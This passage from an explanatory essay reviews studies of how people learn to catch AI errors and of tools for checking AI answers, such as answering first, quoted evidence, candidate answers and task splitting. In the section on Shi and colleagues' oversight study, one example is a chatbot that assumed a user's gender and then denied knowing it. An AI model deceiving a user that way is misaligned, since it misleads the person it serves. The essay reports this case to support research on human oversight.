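| Treats repeated measurements as separate patients | 3 | 0 | 90% |
| Mistakes the kind of variable | 2 | 1 | 70% |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | 2 | 2 | – |
| Claims a cause without a comparison group | 3 | 1 | 55% |

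A total score of four out of ten would not show that she needs different help with different errors. She was sure of the answers that ignored repeated measurements, so she has a gap in her knowledge that she is unaware of. She should go back to that part of the lesson and mark the first wrong step in each of the three answers. She had doubts about the claims about causes but still accepted two of the wrong answers, so she needs a rule for acting on her doubts, such as consulting the statistician whenever her confidence is below 70%.

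She also reviews the correct answers that she rejected. Suppose she rejected two out of ten. Her false-rejection rate is then 20%, and with an error-catching rate of 40%, her d′ is 0.59. On the new problems at the end of the session, she catches seven of the ten errors. Whether she has improved also depends on how many correct answers she rejects. If she still rejects only two of the ten, her d′ rises to 1.37. If she rejects five, her d′ is only 0.52, because she has become more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

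Ten answers of each kind are too few to measure one person's progress reliably, so the teacher should combine results across a class. Half of the class could take the tests before the training, as a comparison group. Without that comparison, the teacher could not rule out that people improved just by getting used to the task.

Some parts of this session have more support than others:

| Part of the session | Evidence or inference |
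|---|---|
| A short lesson on the subject | Evidence: Kruger and Dunning's students marked their own logic answers more accurately after one, but on the same kind of puzzle |
| Stating confidence and getting feedback | Evidence for better calibration, but conflicting evidence for better sensitivity |
| Committing to a verdict before seeing the truth | Inference from the conditions in which people learn from experience |
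| Mixing right and wrong AI answers | Inference: it stops learners from succeeding by rejecting everything |
| Reviewing missed errors by type | Mostly inference: Stringham and colleagues saw better predictions of AI failures, but without a comparison group |
| Judging new problems two days later | Some evidence from Clerc and colleagues, mainly for prompts and follow-up questions |
| Keeping the skill for three months | Inference: none of these experiments with AI tested people after so long |

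Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment offers some further support for immediate feedback. But participants received feedback and payment throughout the experiment, so their improvement may have disappeared when both stopped.

The test after three months should therefore come without feedback or reminders, and its problems should look different from those in the session. If the physiotherapist practised on knees, she might judge an answer about grip strength before and after surgery. If she asks whether the same patients supplied both measurements, she has learned a rule she can use elsewhere, rather than just memorised an example about knees.

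## Tools that support checking as it happens

Most people use chatbots without any training in how to check them. A tool could help the physiotherapist check an answer as she reads it, perhaps by asking for her own view first or by showing her a page from a statistics textbook. Some tools prompt people to use knowledge they already have, while others supply evidence, alternative answers or a breakdown of the task. The physiotherapist doesn't know when a two-sample t-test applies, so a prompt to think harder may not be enough, and the tool would have to make up for what she doesn't know.

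### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest tool hides the AI's answer until the user has given her own, so that she forms an expectation before reading the reply. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites 2021 work by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that requiring users to decide first can reduce over-reliance.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles by working out the missing piece of a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either its explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced it. They could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, whereas confidence stayed level after the AI's answer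 and rose after the explanation.

The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If so, anyone who always adopted its answer would have done far better than 49.8%. Disagreeing with the AI was also a poor reason to suspect it. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the AI would have been right in about two-thirds of disagreements and the person in only about one in eight. A first answer is a useful check only if the user has a reasonable chance of being right. No group saw the AI's answer immediately, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped people or made them cling to their mistakes.

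Answering first may still protect people who already have some expertise. In *EduPanel* (2026), Dong, Lin and Lee asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw an AI's scores and comments and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, producing 26 usable planted errors. Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound scores, which implies a d′ of about 1.1. But they changed their own scores after only 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the sound scores.

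An expert who spotted a planted error already had her own score on record, so keeping that score was a sensible response, not a failure to act on her doubts. In at least 35% of cases, experts neither objected to a planted error nor changed their score, so the error did no harm even though they had missed it. The study had no group that saw the AI's scores first, so it isn't clear how much of this protection came from having the experts score first. Where the researchers had not altered the AI's score, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw it, but some of that drop could have come from rating the videos a second time.

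A first answer can't make up for missing knowledge. One biology video placed DNA replication in the first stage of meiosis, but it happens before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake and identified a specific claim that anyone could look up.

### Prompts to reflect

Other tools use questions to guide the user's thinking. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, about half of the 297 workers had to fill in two panels before the AI drafted their first brief. One had questions about the message, the intended reader and what the reader should do. The other offered ways to divide up the work, including points the brief needed to cover.

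Briefs written with the panels scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than those written without them. People who had used the panels kept a smaller advantage on a second brief written without them. But they also took about 28 minutes on the first brief instead of 16, reported a higher mental load and rated the AI as less helpful. Some might turn the panels off if given the choice, even though the panels improved their work.

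The experiment measured writing quality and had no planted errors, so it doesn't show whether such prompts help people catch mistakes. The prompts mainly help people set a standard, which the physiotherapist could do without knowing any statistics. However, some of the workers' comments suggested that even choosing between goals took expertise.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

A tool can also do some of the research and leave the conclusion to the user. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. They showed different parts of its output to different groups of online workers, who were not professional fact-checkers, and asked them to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate.

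The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. The table compares each group with people who had no assistance:

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and selected quotes | More accurate (79.3%, up from 71.3%) | No clear effect (64.0%, compared with 61.5%) |
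| Verdict alone | More accurate | Less accurate, but possibly by chance |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict, with or without confidence | More accurate (84–86%) | Less accurate |
| Two opposing arguments, each with a verdict | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Only the selected quotes both helped people when the AI was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong. The AI found the quotes, but people still had to decide what they meant. A quote can also be relevant and true even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

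The benefit disappeared as people gained practice. In a later round, people without assistance averaged 82.7% accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the quotes no longer clearly helped, and the full output with a verdict and confidence score made people less accurate than working alone. People may have needed the quotes less once they had developed their own search skills.

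The researchers also tried accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and taking a majority vote among people when it was not. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% with unassisted people and 91.3% with people who saw the quotes. Some of the difference between those two groups may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. With unassisted people in the later round, the same method reached 90.3%.

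### Showing several candidate answers

Seeing a single answer can make the alternatives hard to imagine, so a tool could list several answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this and another kind of assistance with 416 online raters, who made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 problems. The problems included checking facts and deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a plan. Three people judged each problem under each condition, and the researchers took their most common answer.

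With candidate answers, people saw up to three possibilities from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short justification. The researchers shuffled the order and hid the model's confidence so that people would not simply choose its favourite. Group accuracy barely changed, falling from 62.5% without assistance to 61.7% with it. That small difference hid two much larger ones:

| | Sonnet right (65.3% of problems) | Sonnet wrong (34.7% of problems) | All problems |
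|---|---|---|---|
| Group accuracy without assistance | 76.3% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Group accuracy with candidate answers | 83.6% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Difference | +7.3 points | −16.1 points | −0.8 points |
| Contribution to overall accuracy | +4.8 points | −5.6 points | −0.8 points |

The last row multiplies each difference by the share of problems it applies to. For every 1,000 problems, groups with candidate answers got about 48 more right where Sonnet was right, but about 56 fewer where Sonnet was wrong. The problems Sonnet got wrong matter more for supervision, because people could have corrected the model on them. On unsafe robot plans, for example, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%.

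Hiding Sonnet's ranking did not stop it from influencing people's choices. On the deception problems, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Choosing randomly between "yes" and "no" would have been right half the time. The problems may also have been hard for people, but the justifications probably revealed which answer Sonnet ranked first.

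In one of these problems, a chatbot gave a user a statistic about eating disorders that assumed the user was male, then denied knowing the user's gender. The answer key classed the denial as deceptive, as did all three people who worked without assistance. Sonnet's list of answers favored "not deceptive". It also included the correct answer, but justified it weakly, saying that "one could argue" for it. Two of the three people who saw the list chose the wrong answer.

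### Splitting the task into parts

The other assistant in Shi and colleagues' study used Gemini 3 Flash to divide each problem into smaller questions. Gemini filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit, and left the rest for them to answer. Group accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but this overall gain again included a loss. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on problems that Gemini got right and fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those it got wrong.

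On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts and left no blanks in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly reviewing its answers, one small piece at a time.

Splitting a problem can also introduce new errors. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. The three people with assistance each received a different fact to start from, and each named a different wrong director. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the tool didn't show it.

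These results do not establish that the tools caused the differences between conditions, because the conditions come from separate studies and the researchers have no record of assigning people at random. The two tools also used different models, so any difference between them could be due to the method or the model. Neither assistant could search the web, but the versions of Sonnet and Gemini used for comparison could on two sets of factual questions. This may explain much of the 26-point fall in accuracy on one of those sets when people saw candidate answers.

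Both tools appeared to supply knowledge that people lacked on one set of questions, about when to treat social groups differently. The researchers wrote these questions from legislation and medical sources. On the 58 test questions, accuracy was 37.9% without assistance, 69.0% with candidate answers and 72.4% with the task split into parts. But Sonnet alone got 84.5% right, so people using its candidate answers would have done better to accept its answer every time.

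Shi and colleagues also tested whether software could choose between a human answer and an AI answer. Perfect choices between Sonnet's answers and those of people working alone would have reached 78.0% accuracy. But across 260 combinations of problems, models and confidence measures, the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below the more accurate source. The software could not reliably identify cases where people were right and the model was wrong.

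### An assistant that cites court documents

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had more encouraging results in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. When someone in California ignores a lawsuit over a debt, the court can rule against them by default, but it should first check that the claim meets certain legal requirements, and the evidence may be spread over dozens of pages. The researchers' AI assistant assessed whether a case met each requirement and linked its explanation to highlighted quotes and tables in the court file.

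After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although they accepted some that people without it would have avoided.

This assistant showed verdicts, which encouraged over-reliance in several of the fact-checking experiments. One reason it still helped is that it was usually right. Its accuracy averaged about 93% across the seven requirements, while Sonnet was right on only 65.3% of the problems used by Shi and colleagues. If an AI is right with probability p, the effect of a tool on overall accuracy is:

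p × (gain when the AI is right) − (1 − p) × (loss when the AI is wrong)

Candidate answers raise accuracy by 7.3 points when the AI is right and lower it by 16.1 points when it is wrong, so the two effects cancel out when the AI is right about 69% of the time. If the AI were right 93% of the time, the same effects would raise overall accuracy by about 5.7 points, close to the improvement in the court study. A tool can therefore greatly improve overall accuracy while making users much less accurate when the AI is wrong.

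The law students caught most of those mistakes, which suggests that something else helped too. Accuracy improved most clearly on facts they would otherwise have had to search many pages to find, rising from 78% to 88% on the date of the last payment and from 86% to 95% on the balance of the debt. Once the assistant had highlighted the relevant line, a student could quickly see whether it supported the verdict. Tracing who had owned the debt took more reasoning. Students caught half of the six defects of that kind whether or not they had the assistant, though six is too few to prove much.

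Most of the problems in the study by Shi and colleagues had no such line to highlight. People have to interpret a whole conversation to decide whether a message is deceptive, and the model's justification is just another interpretation. The law students had also learned what each requirement meant, so they already had much of the skill needed to judge the evidence the assistant found for them.

### When an explanation can be checked

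Explanations may also help most when people can compare them with the problem itself. Cohen and colleagues tested this kind of support on two types of reasoning, with 20 people in each group and an AI that was right on 60% of the problems. On visual puzzles, people who saw a language model's explanation correctly solved only 16.2% of the problems the AI got wrong. Groups with other kinds of support did somewhat better, but the differences could have been due to chance.

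On logic questions from the LSAT, people who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected 47.5% of its mistakes, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answers. They also agreed with more of its correct answers (89.2%, compared with 62.5%), so their overall accuracy was 72.5%, higher than both the other group's 48.5% and the 60% the AI scored alone.

A reader can compare an explanation of a verbal argument with the passage, sentence by sentence, but it's harder to match a written explanation to a visual pattern. This could explain the different results, but so could the small groups or the use of different models and different people in the two experiments. The paper also prints the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for correcting mistakes, so the evidence for an improvement in correcting mistakes is less clear than the percentages suggest.

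For the physiotherapist, a tool like the court assistant could quote a textbook's rule about when a two-sample t-test applies, next to the spreadsheet columns that list the same patients twice. But this would work only if the tool selected the right passage. If it searched for passages that supported the chatbot's answer, it might quote a sentence saying that t-tests compare averages, which is true but would falsely reassure her. She would also need a different kind of help to notice that her study had no comparison group, because the tool would have nothing in her spreadsheet to highlight.
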